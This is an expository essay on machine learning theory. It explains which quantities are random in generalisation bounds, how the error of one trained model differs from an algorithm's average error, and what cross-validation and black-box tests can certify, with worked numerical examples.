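# What generalisation guarantees mean once the training set is fixed

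## Finding what is random in a generalisation bound

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new examples than on its training examples. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved an early one in 1971. Many later bounds are based on the size of the family of models, the stability of the training procedure, or how strongly a model depends on its data. Most include a clause such as "with probability at least 95 per cent over the draw of the training set". The 95 per cent is a share of all the training sets that could have been drawn.

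People who train models usually start from an existing dataset, such as the image collections CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and want to know about the one model they trained on it. Whether a generalisation bound helps them depends on which of its quantities are random and which are fixed. To tell them apart, we need the set-up that nearly all the theorems share.

### The set-up and its notation

An example z is an input together with its label, such as a photograph and the word "frog". Theorists assume that examples come from an unknown **population distribution** P, which gives the probability of each input-label pair. A **training set** S is a list of n examples z₁, …, zₙ. The standard assumption is that they are **i.i.d.** (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same P.

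A model h (also called a hypothesis or predictor) is a rule that assigns a label to any input. A learning algorithm takes a training set S and returns a model, written hₛ. Training a neural network adds further randomness, because a random number generator sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. A single number, the seed, determines the generator's output.

A loss function ℓ(h, z) scores the model h on the example z. Throughout this section the loss lies between 0 and 1. The plainest case is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Two averages of the loss matter:

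- the **population risk** R(h), the expected loss of h on a new example from P;
- the **training error** Rₛ(h), the average loss of h on the n examples in S.

The **generalisation gap** is the population risk minus the training error. We can compute the training error from the data, but we would need to know P to compute the population risk. An upper bound on the gap is therefore useful, because adding it to the training error gives an upper bound on the population risk.

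Before anyone collects the data, the training set S is random. The learned model hₛ depends on S, so the model, its training error and its population risk are random too. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates this with papayas. On an island where 70 per cent of papayas are tasty, a learner may happen to taste only bad ones, conclude that no papaya is worth eating, and be wrong about 70 per cent of the fruit. With five papayas, the chance of that is 0.3⁵, about one in 410. Once the learner has tasted the five papayas, the model is fixed, and its population risk is a single number that the learner does not know. That number is a different quantity from the algorithm's average risk over all the training sets it might have received.

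### One model, picked before the data

Suppose someone writes down a single model h before collecting anything. Its loss on each training example is then a random number between 0 and 1. The n numbers are independent of one another and share the same mean, R(h), and the training error is their average. Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result of probability theory, limits how far such an average strays from its mean:

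Probability that |R(h) − Rₛ(h)| > ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²).

The leading 2 allows for misses in both directions. Now pick a **confidence parameter** δ, the largest probability of failure that one is willing to accept, set the right-hand side equal to δ, and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Dividing by 2n = 100,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0061, so for at least 95 per cent of the training sets of this size that could be drawn, the training error of h is within 0.61 percentage points of its population risk. Lowering δ to 0.001 widens the margin only to 0.87 points, but halving the margin at the same δ takes four times as many examples.

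Only the training set is random in this inequality. P and h are fixed, so R(h) is a fixed number. As McAllester (2017) remarks in *Some Generalization Theory*, the training error of a fixed model varies from one training set to another, and the probability measures only that variation.

The inequality |R(h) − Rₛ(h)| ≤ ε holds on some of the possible training sets of n examples, which are good datasets for h, and fails on the rest, which are bad ones. Hoeffding's result limits the total probability of the bad datasets to δ. For example, suppose h has a true error rate of 20 per cent and n = 10. At δ = 0.05 the formula gives a margin of 43 points, so a dataset is bad only if h gets seven or more of its ten examples wrong. The binomial formula puts the probability of that at 0.09 per cent. The 5 per cent is therefore an upper limit, and the true probability of a bad dataset can be far lower.

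### Why the learned model does not fit the inequality

We cannot simply replace h with hₛ, the model learned from S. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) spends several pages on why this fails, and the explanation depends on identifying what is random at every line.

The faulty argument treats S as fixed when it takes hₛ to be one particular model, then as random when it relates the training error to the population risk. Once S is fixed, the losses of hₛ on the training examples are constants, so their average over repeated draws is just the training error. Hoeffding's inequality then shows only that the training error is close to itself. To bring in the population risk, the examples have to be random draws from P. But hₛ then changes with the examples, so the condition that the model was picked beforehand no longer holds.

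The inequality also fails to apply if S stays random throughout, because neither of its conditions holds. Each training example helped select the model being evaluated, so the losses are no longer independent, and their expected value is in general no longer the population risk. Examples not used in training avoid this problem because they are still random after hₛ is fixed.

An algorithm that memorises its training set shows how badly the inequality can fail when hₛ is put in. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and inputs never repeat. The algorithm stores every training example, returns the stored label for an input it has seen, and answers "heads" for everything else. Its training error is 0 and its population risk is 50 per cent, so the gap is 50 percentage points on every possible training set. If the inequality held with hₛ put in, the gap would be at most 0.61 points on 95 per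 cent of them.

Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each stored table separately. If we fix the table built from some particular S₀ and draw fresh training sets, it scores close to 50 per cent on nearly all of them. The rare bad datasets for this table include S₀ and others that largely overlap with it. But the algorithm always pairs a table with the dataset it was built from, which is bad for it. Nagarajan makes the general point that, for each model, the inequality limits how large the set of bad datasets can be but gives no information about which datasets belong to it. The inequality therefore doesn't settle whether S belongs to the bad set of hₛ, which is what one needs to know.

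### Covering a whole class at once

One remedy is to ask for more from the start. Let H be a class of M models, settled before the data arrive, that contains every model the algorithm could return from any training set. The aim is a margin ε that holds for all M models on the same dataset. The tool is the **union bound**, the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Each model fails with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²), so the probability that any of them fails is at most 2M exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

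ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

For a class of a million models, with n and δ as before, the logarithm rises from 3.69 to 17.5 and the margin from 0.61 to 1.32 percentage points. The margin only a little more than doubles because M enters through its logarithm. The bound now covers the learned model, because hₛ is a member of H whichever S is drawn, and on at least 95 per cent of datasets the inequality holds for every member. Theorists call this **uniform convergence**, meaning that training error and population risk are close for all the models in a class at once.

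The one-model result and the class result differ in the order of two phrases. In the one-model result, for every model, on at least 95 per cent of training sets, the gap is small. In the class result, on at least 95 per cent of training sets, for every model in the class, the gap is small. Similarly, if each of a thousand employees is at work on 95 per cent of days, there may still be no day when all thousand are there. For the class result, we first fix P, the class, n and δ, then draw S at random, then choose a model by any method, with full access to S. Only choices made after the draw can depend on the data.

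Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate the union bound with a large circle whose points are the possible training sets. Each bad model has a coloured oval containing the datasets on which it looks good. A dataset outside every oval cannot mislead the algorithm. Together the ovals form one bad set for the whole class, and the union bound adds up their areas.

How much this addition overcounts depends on how much the ovals overlap. Suppose a million models had their answers to every possible yes-or-no question fixed by independent coin flips before anyone gathered data. Each has a population risk of 50 per cent. On a training set of 50,000 examples, their training errors scatter around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. About 6,600 of the models have training errors more than 0.61 points away from 50 per cent, and the lowest training error is about 48.9 per cent. An algorithm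 that returns the model with the lowest training error will therefore show a gap of about 1.1 points on practically every dataset. The one-model margin of 0.61 points almost always fails for that model, while the class margin of 1.32 points holds narrowly.

In real classes, different models often share bad datasets. Two neural networks whose weights differ in the last decimal place give nearly the same answers and have nearly the same bad datasets, but the union bound adds the probabilities of both sets as if they didn't overlap. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech use this overlap to motivate the Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, which counts the distinct ways a class can label n points instead of counting its models.

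Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, point out that a model with d parameters, each stored in 64 bits, belongs to a class of at most 2 to the power 64d models. With 50,000 examples, the margin in the counting formula above passes 100 percentage points at about 2,250 parameters. Beyond that the bound is vacuous, because it permits any error rate. Modern networks have millions of parameters or more, so theorists looked for bounds that depend on the algorithm or on the data. In some settings, no uniform bound can succeed.

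### Three kinds of guarantee

Bounds for a particular algorithm involve two sources of chance, the draw of the training set and the seed. A theorem can average over each source or hold with a stated probability over it, and this choice determines what a reader may conclude about one dataset. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues arrange the results by how specific they are, and the table follows their order.

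| Kind of guarantee | What the probability covers | What the theorem averages over | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average over datasets | Nothing; there is no δ | Training set and seed | The mean gap across all training sets and seeds |
| High probability over datasets | The draw of the training set | Seed | For at least 1 − δ of training sets, the mean gap of the models that different seeds would give on that set |
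| High probability over dataset and seed | The joint draw of training set and seed | Nothing | For at least 1 − δ of the pairs, the gap of the single model that came out |

An average over datasets is the weakest of these guarantees for someone with one dataset. A mean gap of 1 point could mean a gap of zero on 98 per cent of training sets and 50 points on the other 2 per cent. An average guarantee is also the easiest to prove. *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2022) traces a technical difference between two families of bounds to the fact that limiting the expected gap is easier than limiting the probability of a large one. The classical average-case bound for losses between 0 and 1 is √(I/(2n)), where I is the mutual information between the training set and the learned model, a measure of how much one could learn about the data from the model.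 An algorithm that ignores its data has I = 0, so its mean gap is zero.

The best-known results in the table's middle row are the PAC-Bayesian bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). They treat the outcome of training as a probability distribution over models. Before seeing the data, one fixes a distribution π, the prior. Training on S then leads to a distribution ρₛ, the posterior, which here describes how often each model would come out under different seeds. A quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(ρₛ‖π), measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is zero if the two coincide. On at least 1 − δ of training sets, the mean gap of models drawn from ρₛ is at most

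√( (KL(ρₛ‖π) + ln(ξ/δ)) / (2n) ),

where ξ is a correction that is never more than 2 + √(2n). With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a divergence of 500 gives a limit of 7.1 percentage points and a divergence of 5,000 gives 22.4.

For a finite or countable class, McAllester uses a weighted union bound. Each model h gets a share π(h)δ of the permitted failure probability, and the shares sum to δ. A model with a larger prior weight π(h) gets a tighter bound. Equal weights on a million models give the same logarithm of a million as the ordinary union bound. Unequal weights let a theorist favour, before seeing the data, the kind of model they expect training to produce.

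The joint version replaces the average over seeds with a model drawn once, and replaces the divergence with the logarithm of the ratio ρₛ(h)/π(h) evaluated at that model. Such bounds are called "single-draw" or "disintegrated". According to Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density*, the PAC-Bayesian form suits a system that draws a fresh model every time someone uses the algorithm, while the single-draw form suits a system that draws a model once and keeps it. Most people who train a neural network run the training once and deploy the result, so the single-draw form suits their case.

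*On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) describes learning a posterior from S, sampling one model from it, and deploying that model with its own guarantee. The drawback, according to *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021), is that the disintegrated bound holds only for the one posterior that a fixed algorithm produces from S. The classical bound holds for all posteriors at once, so one can choose among them after looking at the data.

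A guarantee that holds for 95 per cent of the pairs of dataset and seed may still fail for every seed on some datasets, provided that those datasets make up no more than 5 per cent of the total. Retraining with a new seed would not help someone who held one of them. Some proofs treat the two sources of randomness separately. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (2019) assumes that the algorithm is stable for all but a fraction δ of seeds, proves the bound over datasets for any such seed, and combines the two by a union bound into a guarantee with probability 1 − 2δ over both. If the algorithm uses no randomness, the last two rows of the table coincide. A uniform convergence bound covers every model in the class, and therefore every seed, so Hellström and Durisi count it as stronger than either row, though they add that it tends to be crude for modern algorithms.

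### When the value of the bound comes from the data

The margins of 0.61 and 1.32 points depend only on n, δ and M, so one can compute them before collecting any examples. Hellström and Durisi call such bounds data-independent and note that they are useful for planning. For example, by the union-bound formula, reducing the margin for a million models to 1 point takes about 87,500 examples. A **data-dependent bound** is computed from the training set. The PAC-Bayesian formula gives such a bound, because the posterior changes with S. Data-dependent bounds are often tighter, and they seem better suited to a person with one dataset because they are computed from that dataset. The 95 per cent still refers to the random draw of training sets, however, and not to that particular dataset.

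Empirical Rademacher complexity, named after the mathematician Hans Rademacher, shows why this does not follow. It measures how well a class of models can match pure noise on the inputs at hand. Toss a coin for every training example and write σᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Find the model in the class whose losses line up best with these random signs. Then average the result over all possible tosses, with the training set held fixed:

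Radₛ = average over σ of the maximum over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓ(h, zᵢ).

A class with a single model scores 0, because one fixed list of losses has no tendency to agree with coin flips. A class that can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on S scores about one half. The standard theorem is that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, for every h in H,

R(h) ≤ Rₛ(h) + 2 Radₛ + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

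With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 1.8 points. If Radₛ is 0.02, the limit on the gap is 5.8 points. If Radₛ is one half, the limit is above 100 points and the bound is vacuous. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues expect roughly this for deep networks, because these can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly. They also note that calculating Radₛ exactly would mean solving 2ⁿ fitting problems, so in practice one has to bound it from above or estimate it from a sample of coin tosses.

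Radₛ is defined on the actual training set, and the coin tosses are its only source of randomness. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) states the theorem as a probability, over S, of an inequality that contains Radₛ. Both the gap and Radₛ therefore vary with the training set, and δ limits the probability of drawing a set whose gap exceeds the bound computed from that same set.

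The factor of 3 in the last term reflects how the usual proof splits δ. Half covers datasets on which the training errors stray too far from the population risks, and half covers datasets on which Radₛ is misleadingly low compared with its average over all datasets. The second half is needed only because Radₛ is itself computed from random data. Using this measured value instead of the average adds twice 0.61 points to the margin.

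Suppose the divergence in the PAC-Bayesian bound above is 500 on 90 per cent of all possible training sets and 5,000 on the other 10 per cent. The bound is then 7.1 points on the larger group and 22.4 on the smaller. Suppose also that the bound fails on 4 per cent of all training sets, which the theorem allows, and that all these failures are in the smaller group. Then the bound fails on 40 per cent of the training sets where its value is 22.4. Someone who computes 22.4 from a dataset and attaches "95 per cent" to it is using the failure rate across all datasets, but the rate among datasets with that value is eight times the permitted 5 per cent. The theorem allows this because it limits only the total failure rate, not how the failures are spread. Bounds this loose probably fail far less often than the theorem allows, but showing that would require a separate argument about P and the algorithm.

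## Choosing between an algorithm's average error and the error of the model in hand

An error rate of 5 per cent can be the error of one trained model, or the average error of all the models that a training method would produce from different training sets. People often quote these figures without saying which they mean. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, describe a typical case in which researchers claim that logistic regression, as a method, performs well on some problem, but their evidence is only a test of a single logistic regression model on held-out examples.

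### The two risks and who needs them

The **model risk** is R(hₛ), the population risk of the one model that the algorithm returned from the training set S. The **algorithm risk** is the average of the model risk over random training sets of the same size and, if training uses a seed, over random seeds as well:

R̄ = average of R(hₛ) over S and the seed.

The algorithm's average error, R̄, depends on the population distribution P, the algorithm and the number of examples n, but not on any particular dataset. The risk of the model trained on a given dataset is usually somewhat above or below R̄.

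On the papaya island, the unlucky learner who tasted five bad papayas has a model risk of 70 per cent. If every other learner declares all the fruit tasty, each of them has a model risk of 30 per cent, and the algorithm risk, which is the average over all learners, is 30.1 per cent. That is about 40 points below the unlucky learner's model risk.

Anyone who deploys a single model needs the model risk. A hospital that has trained a model to flag a disease will use that model on its patients, not the models it might have obtained from other samples. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (Younes, 2025) treats the error of the predictor built from the given training set as the quantity of primary interest. Someone who proposes a new training method needs the algorithm risk, because other people will run the method on their own data. Both risks matter to a company that retrains its spam filter every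 week on fresh data. The average risk of the 52 models it uses over a year should be close to the algorithm risk, but a bad model in any one week still affects the company.

### How an average hides bad datasets

Suppose algorithm A returns a model with 5 per cent error from every dataset, while algorithm B returns a perfect model from nine datasets in ten and a model with 50 per cent error from the tenth. Both have an algorithm risk, or average error over datasets, of 5 per cent. If a thousand clinics each collect their own data and train a model to answer a balanced yes-or-no question, A gives all of them a usable model, while B gives about 900 clinics a perfect model and about 100 a model that does no better than guessing.

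Suppose algorithm A always returns a model with 5 per cent error, while algorithm B returns a perfect model on 90 per cent of datasets and one with 50 per cent error on the rest. Both average 5 per cent, so a bound on the average cannot distinguish them. A high-probability bound can, but the comparison depends on δ, the probability with which we allow the bound to fail. If δ is 10 per cent, the best possible limit on the error is 0 for B and 5 per cent for A. If δ is 5 per cent, it is 50 per cent for B and still 5 per cent for A. Testing on ten held-out examples would reveal a bad model from B with probability 99.9 per cent, so someone who can check the model and collect new data may prefer B, but someone with one dataset and no means of checking is safer with A.

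An average does imply a weak high-probability guarantee, because a risk is never negative. If the model risk is at least t on a fraction p of the datasets, those datasets alone contribute at least p × t to the average, so p is at most R̄/t. This is **Markov's inequality**. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

R(hₛ) ≤ R̄/δ.

With R̄ = 5 per cent and δ = 0.1, Markov's limit is 50 per cent, which is the error of B on its bad datasets. With δ = 0.05 the limit is 100 per cent, so it is vacuous. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies the limit by 50, but the same change widened the Hoeffding margin in the previous section only from 0.61 to 0.87 percentage points.

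Markov's inequality applies to the risk but not to the generalisation gap, which can be negative. The mean gap can be zero even if the gap is +20 points on half the datasets and −20 on the other half. To use a bound on the mean gap, such as the one based on mutual information, we must first add the average training error to bound the mean risk R̄. Dividing that by δ then bounds the risk with probability at least 1 − δ.

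### An algorithm with an optimal average and a poor guarantee

An algorithm with the best possible average error does not necessarily do well on nearly every dataset. Manfred Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that one well-known algorithm of this kind, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, did. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) refuted the conjecture.

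The labels here are 0 or 1, and some function in a known class labels every input correctly. The VC dimension d of the class (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. To label a new input x, the algorithm takes the n training inputs together with x and lists every pattern of labels that the class can give them. It joins two patterns by an edge if they differ at a single input. Every edge has a direction, which the algorithm's designer chose in advance. The training labels rule out all but one or two patterns. If one remains, it gives the label of x. If two remain, they differ only at x, so an edge joins them, and the algorithm uses the pattern the edge points to.

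Each edge that points away from the true pattern causes an error if the input at which its two patterns differ is the new one. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Warmuth proved in 1994 that the designer can always choose directions so that at most d edges point away from any pattern. All n + 1 inputs come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the new one, and the algorithm risk is at most d/(n + 1). This is close to the best possible average. By Markov's inequality, the error of the model in hand is at most d/((n + 1)δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The best limit that any algorithm can guarantee with that probability is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n. For d = 10, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the average is at most 0.02 per cent, Markov's limit is 2 per cent and the best possible limit, ignoring constant factors, is 0.03 per cent.

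Warmuth conjectured that any good choice of edge directions would reach the best possible limit. Aden-Ali and colleagues illustrate why this is false with the class of functions that equal 1 on at most one input, which has VC dimension 1. Let the inputs be the numbers 1 to 2n, all equally likely, and let the true function be 0 everywhere. After seeing n distinct inputs labelled 0, the algorithm must decide for each unseen input whether it is the one exception. The designer may direct one edge wrongly in each group of n + 1 inputs, which allows one mistake per group. If the designer places these mistakes at random, hardly any training set has more than a few.

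A malicious designer would concentrate the mistakes on a few training sets. Aden-Ali and colleagues do this with a rule from error-correcting codes, which selects the training sets whose sum leaves a chosen remainder when divided by 2n + 1. Two selected sets cannot differ in just one member, because their sums would then leave different remainders. No group of n + 1 inputs therefore contains two selected sets, so the designer can make the algorithm wrong on every unseen input after training on any selected set, while staying within the limit on average error.

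With n = 2 the inputs are 1 to 4, and the pairs {1, 4} and {2, 3} both add up to 5. Every group of three inputs contains exactly one of these pairs. The groups {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4} contain the first, and {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} contain the second. An algorithm trained on {1, 4} can then label both 2 and 3 wrongly, which is half of all the inputs. For general n, dividing the sum of a training set by 2n + 1 gives one of 2n + 1 possible remainders, so at least 1/(2n + 1) of the training sets must share a remainder. The error is 50 per cent on those sets and zero on the others. This is similar to algorithm B, except that the bad datasets become rarer as n grows.

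The full theorem covers many familiar classes, including intervals on a line and half-spaces in two or more dimensions. For a wide range of δ, there is a distribution and a one-inclusion algorithm with optimal average risk whose risk is at least a constant times d/(nδ) on at least a fraction δ of training sets. The limit from Markov's inequality is therefore the best one can get from the average alone, apart from the constant. The theorem does not imply that one-inclusion algorithms usually behave like this, because the directions were chosen to make the risk large and the distribution was fitted to n and δ. For some classes, a different choice of directions gives an algorithm with the best possible high-probability limit.

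Someone who has only a guarantee on an algorithm's average error can get a high-probability guarantee by splitting the data into roughly ln(1/δ) parts, training a model on each, and choosing the one that tests best. This works because the training sets are unlikely to all be bad. With Algorithm B, three independent training sets are all bad with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. However, each model sees fewer examples. For the one-inclusion algorithm, the resulting error bound is of order (d/n) × ln(1/δ), where the logarithm multiplies d instead of being added to it.

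### What cross-validation estimates

Most practitioners estimate the risk from their data instead of deriving bounds on it, and where data are scarce they usually do so by **cross-validation**. They divide the examples into, say, ten equal parts called folds. For each fold, they train a model on the other nine and measure its loss on that fold, then average the losses. Usually they then train once more on all the data and deploy that last model. None of the folds can serve as a test of it, because it was trained on all of them. Younes warns that the cross-validation average estimates the average error of the algorithm, not necessarily the error of the current model.

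Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, made this warning precise for linear regression. Write X for the inputs in the training set (each a list of numbers called features) and Y for the labels. They distinguish three targets that cross-validation might estimate:

- **Err_XY**, the error of the model fitted to this X and this Y, which is the model risk;
- **Err_X**, the average error over all the labels that could have come with these same inputs;
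- **Err**, the average over both inputs and labels, which is the algorithm risk.

Their theorem concerns the Gaussian linear model, in which each label is a fixed linear combination of the features plus normally distributed noise with the same variance for every example. The algorithm is ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimise the squared training error, and the loss is the squared error. Under these conditions, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of Err_XY given X.

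The proof has three steps.

1. The true error of the fitted model depends on the labels only through the fitted coefficients, because these determine all its predictions.
2. The cross-validation estimate depends on the labels only through the residuals, the differences between the labels and the predictions of the model fitted to all the data. To see this, add any linear function of the features to the labels. In each fold the fitted coefficients shift by the same linear function, so the predictions move exactly as much as the labels, and the errors stay as they were. Now choose the linear function that subtracts the fitted model's own predictions. The labels turn into the residuals, and the estimate has not changed.
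3. In the Gaussian linear model, the fitted coefficients and the residuals are independent given X. This is a classical result of regression theory.

The cross-validation estimate and the true error are therefore functions of independent quantities, so they are independent. Bates and colleagues conclude that if two laboratories have the same inputs X but collected their labels independently, cross-validation on the first laboratory's data gives no better estimate of the error of the first laboratory's model than cross-validation on the second laboratory's data.

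How much this matters depends on how far Err_XY varies from its average. The formulas in their proofs give an Err of 1.25 for 100 examples, 20 independent normally distributed features and a noise variance of 1. The randomness of the labels makes Err_XY vary around Err with a standard deviation of about 0.09, while the inputs contribute only 0.01. Err_X is therefore almost equal to Err, and cross-validation estimates both better than it estimates Err_XY. In general, if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples n, the variance due to the labels shrinks like 1/n and the variance due to the inputs like 1/n².

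With a fixed number of features and plenty of data, the error of the model in hand is close to the algorithm's average error. For 20 features and 2,000 examples, the standard deviation of Err_XY falls to about 0.003, roughly a tenth of the uncertainty in the cross-validation estimate. The estimate is still independent of how far the model's error deviates from the average, but that deviation is too small to matter.

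### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers several other ways of estimating error, including the bootstrap (which trains on random resamples of the data) and splitting the data once and then refitting on all of it. It does not cover other kinds of model, because its proof relies on the independence of coefficients and residuals, which is special to least squares with Gaussian noise.

Beyond that setting the evidence comes from simulation. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) reports fitting least squares to 1,000 simulated datasets of 90 examples and 10 features, with absolute error in place of squared error. The estimates and the true errors of the fitted models were almost independent, although their averages, 0.859 and 0.851, nearly agreed. The proof above would also cover this case, since absolute errors depend only on the residuals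 too. For logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small correlation, though larger than for least squares. For ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients, the correlation rose to as much as 15 per cent when the penalty was strong. They suggest that a penalised model overfits less, so the data are in a sense fresher when cross-validation reuses them. They ran no experiments on neural networks.

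Cross-validation can sometimes detect a problem with the particular dataset. For Algorithm B, this depends on what makes a dataset bad. If bad datasets are those with too few examples of some rare case, removing a tenth of the data will usually leave a bad dataset bad, and cross-validation will report an error near 50 per cent. If a dataset is bad because the total of some count is odd, removing a tenth of the data may leave the total odd or make it even, so cross-validation can't show whether the full dataset is bad.

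### Intervals that are too narrow

The same paper by Bates and colleagues shows that the usual confidence intervals for cross-validation can be unreliable. They simulated 1,000 datasets with 90 examples and 1,000 features each, of which only four features affected the label. The best possible classifier was wrong 20 per cent of the time. They fitted logistic regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, ran ten-fold cross-validation, and computed the usual 90 per cent confidence interval from the spread of the 90 individual errors. The intervals missed the true error 31 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 10 per cent.

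This failure comes from correlation among the 90 errors, not from the independence theorem. The usual formula treats the errors as independent, but every example is used both to train models and to test them, which makes the errors correlated. The variance of their average was about 2.65 times what the formula gave, so the intervals were too narrow by a factor of 1.6. A correlation of just 2 per cent between every pair of errors would increase the variance by about that much, because each error is paired with 89 others. Changing the target does not help. In a further experiment with the same set-up, the intervals missed the model risk 28 per cent of the time and the algorithm risk 30 per cent.

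Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no unbiased estimate of this variance exists from a single run of cross-validation. Bates and colleagues therefore run cross-validation many times inside a larger loop. They set aside one fold, cross-validate on the rest, and compare the estimate with the average loss on that fold. The mean squared difference is the squared error of cross-validation plus the sampling noise of the held-out average. Subtracting an estimate of the noise leaves an estimate of cross-validation's squared error. The resulting intervals were about 1.5 times as wide and missed the model risk 13 per cent of the time. Computing them takes about a thousand times as many model fits.

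These intervals are for the model risk, even though cross-validation estimates the algorithm risk better. The authors chose the model risk because they know how to estimate cross-validation's squared error for it, but not for the algorithm risk. The independence theorem still allows a valid interval for the model in hand, but the interval must be wide enough to allow for a deviation that cross-validation cannot detect.

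### Certifying an algorithm without assumptions

Bates and colleagues work with a known form of data and a known algorithm, while Luo and Barber ask what is possible when both are unknown. The task is to use N examples to certify that the algorithm risk, for training sets of size n, is below a threshold τ. They allow any **black-box test**, a procedure that can run the algorithm any number of times on subsamples, altered data or invented data, and can inspect every resulting model, but has no access to the code. One example is to run cross-validation and compare the result with τ.

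The test must be valid for every algorithm and every distribution, meaning that if the algorithm risk is τ or more, the test issues a certificate with probability at most α, such as 5 per cent. The **power** of the test is the probability that it certifies an algorithm whose risk is below τ. A test that ignores the data and issues certificates at random 5 per cent of the time is valid and has a power of 5 per cent, so a useful test needs much higher power.

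If the loss has no upper limit, no black-box test beats random certificates. For a bounded loss and infinitely many possible examples, Luo and Barber prove that, apart from a correction to τ that is negligible for large N,

power ≤ α × (1 + (R̄ − τ)/(τ − Rmax))^(N/n),

where Rmax is the largest risk that any model could have under P. Both differences in the fraction are negative, so the bracket is above 1. The exponent N/n is the number of separate training sets of size n that the data could fill. The table gives the limit for α = 5 per cent and Rmax = 100 per cent.

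| N/n | Threshold 50%, algorithm risk 0% | Threshold 10%, algorithm risk 0% | Threshold 10%, algorithm risk 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 80% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| 10 | no limit | 14% | 8.6% |
| 25 | no limit | 70% | 19% |
| 50 | no limit | no limit | 75% |

The exponent has a short explanation when the algorithm never errs. If there are infinitely many possible examples, we can choose one that the test has practically no chance of trying. We then modify the algorithm so that it returns a model that is always wrong if the chosen example is in its training set, and otherwise behaves as before. We also change the distribution slightly, so that the chosen example appears in a fraction τ of training sets of size n. The modified algorithm has a risk of at least τ, so the test may certify it with probability at most α. But the chosen example is absent from all N examples with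 probability (1 − τ)^(N/n), and the test then runs exactly as it would with the original algorithm. The test's power on the original algorithm is therefore at most α/(1 − τ)^(N/n), which is the bound above with R̄ = 0.

Luo and Barber work through the case of N = n + 1. The labels are yes or no, equally common, and some classifier predicts them perfectly. The threshold is 50 per cent, so the test only has to determine whether the algorithm beats guessing. One simple test trains the algorithm on n examples, has it predict the last, and issues a certificate with probability 2α only if the prediction is right. An algorithm that guesses is right half the time, so it gets a certificate with probability α, as validity requires. An algorithm that is always right gets one with probability 2α, or 10 per cent at the usual α of 5 per cent. By the theorem, no black-box test can do noticeably better,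 however it resamples.

With more data, the same idea can be applied by splitting the N examples into batches of n + 1, training on the first n examples of each batch and testing on the last. Each batch gives one independent trial whose chance of error is exactly the average error R̄. Although each batch provides only one test result, the method's power nearly reaches the theoretical limit for strict thresholds.

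Evaluating one fitted model is easier than evaluating the algorithm that produced it, because the held-out examples are still random draws once the model is fixed. Suppose someone trains on 50,000 examples and holds out 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points for the model's error rate. For the algorithm's average error, the ratio N/n of all available examples to training examples is only 1.2, and a test has less than a 6 per cent chance of certifying that this error is below 10 per cent, even if the algorithm is perfect.

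Luo and Barber's result differs from that of Bates and colleagues, who found the algorithm risk easier to estimate than the model risk, because the two papers make different assumptions and use the data differently. In the Gaussian linear model with normally distributed features, the algorithm risk is a simple function of the noise variance, the number of examples and the number of features. One dataset is enough to estimate it, because the assumptions determine how the algorithm would behave on other datasets. Luo and Barber make no such assumptions, so estimating the algorithm risk requires further training sets. For the model risk, Bates and colleagues consider a final model trained on all the data, while Luo and Barber hold some examples out of training.

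The black-box limit is also a worst case, because it comes from demanding protection against rigged algorithms that nobody would write on purpose. Luo and Barber acknowledge that estimating the algorithm risk is relatively straightforward for a simple method that one can analyse, such as nearest neighbours, even if the distribution is unknown. They also leave open the case where the number of possible examples is finite but enormous, as it is for digital images. A test could then try every example in principle, but no computer could carry it out.

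### Why stability helps so little

A natural way to exclude rigged algorithms is to assume stability, meaning that dropping one training example barely changes the model's predictions. Let β be the average change in the loss on a new example when one training example is dropped. For an algorithm that uses no randomness, Luo and Barber show that the average distance between the model risk and the algorithm risk is at most 2nβ. This holds because swapping the n examples one at a time turns the training set into an independent one, and each swap changes the loss by at most 2β on average.

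If β is much smaller than 1/n, the two risks are nearly equal, so testing a single model on held-out data gives an estimate of the algorithm risk. This condition is strict. With 50,000 training examples, β would have to be at most one in ten million for the formula to bound the average gap between the two risks at 1 point.

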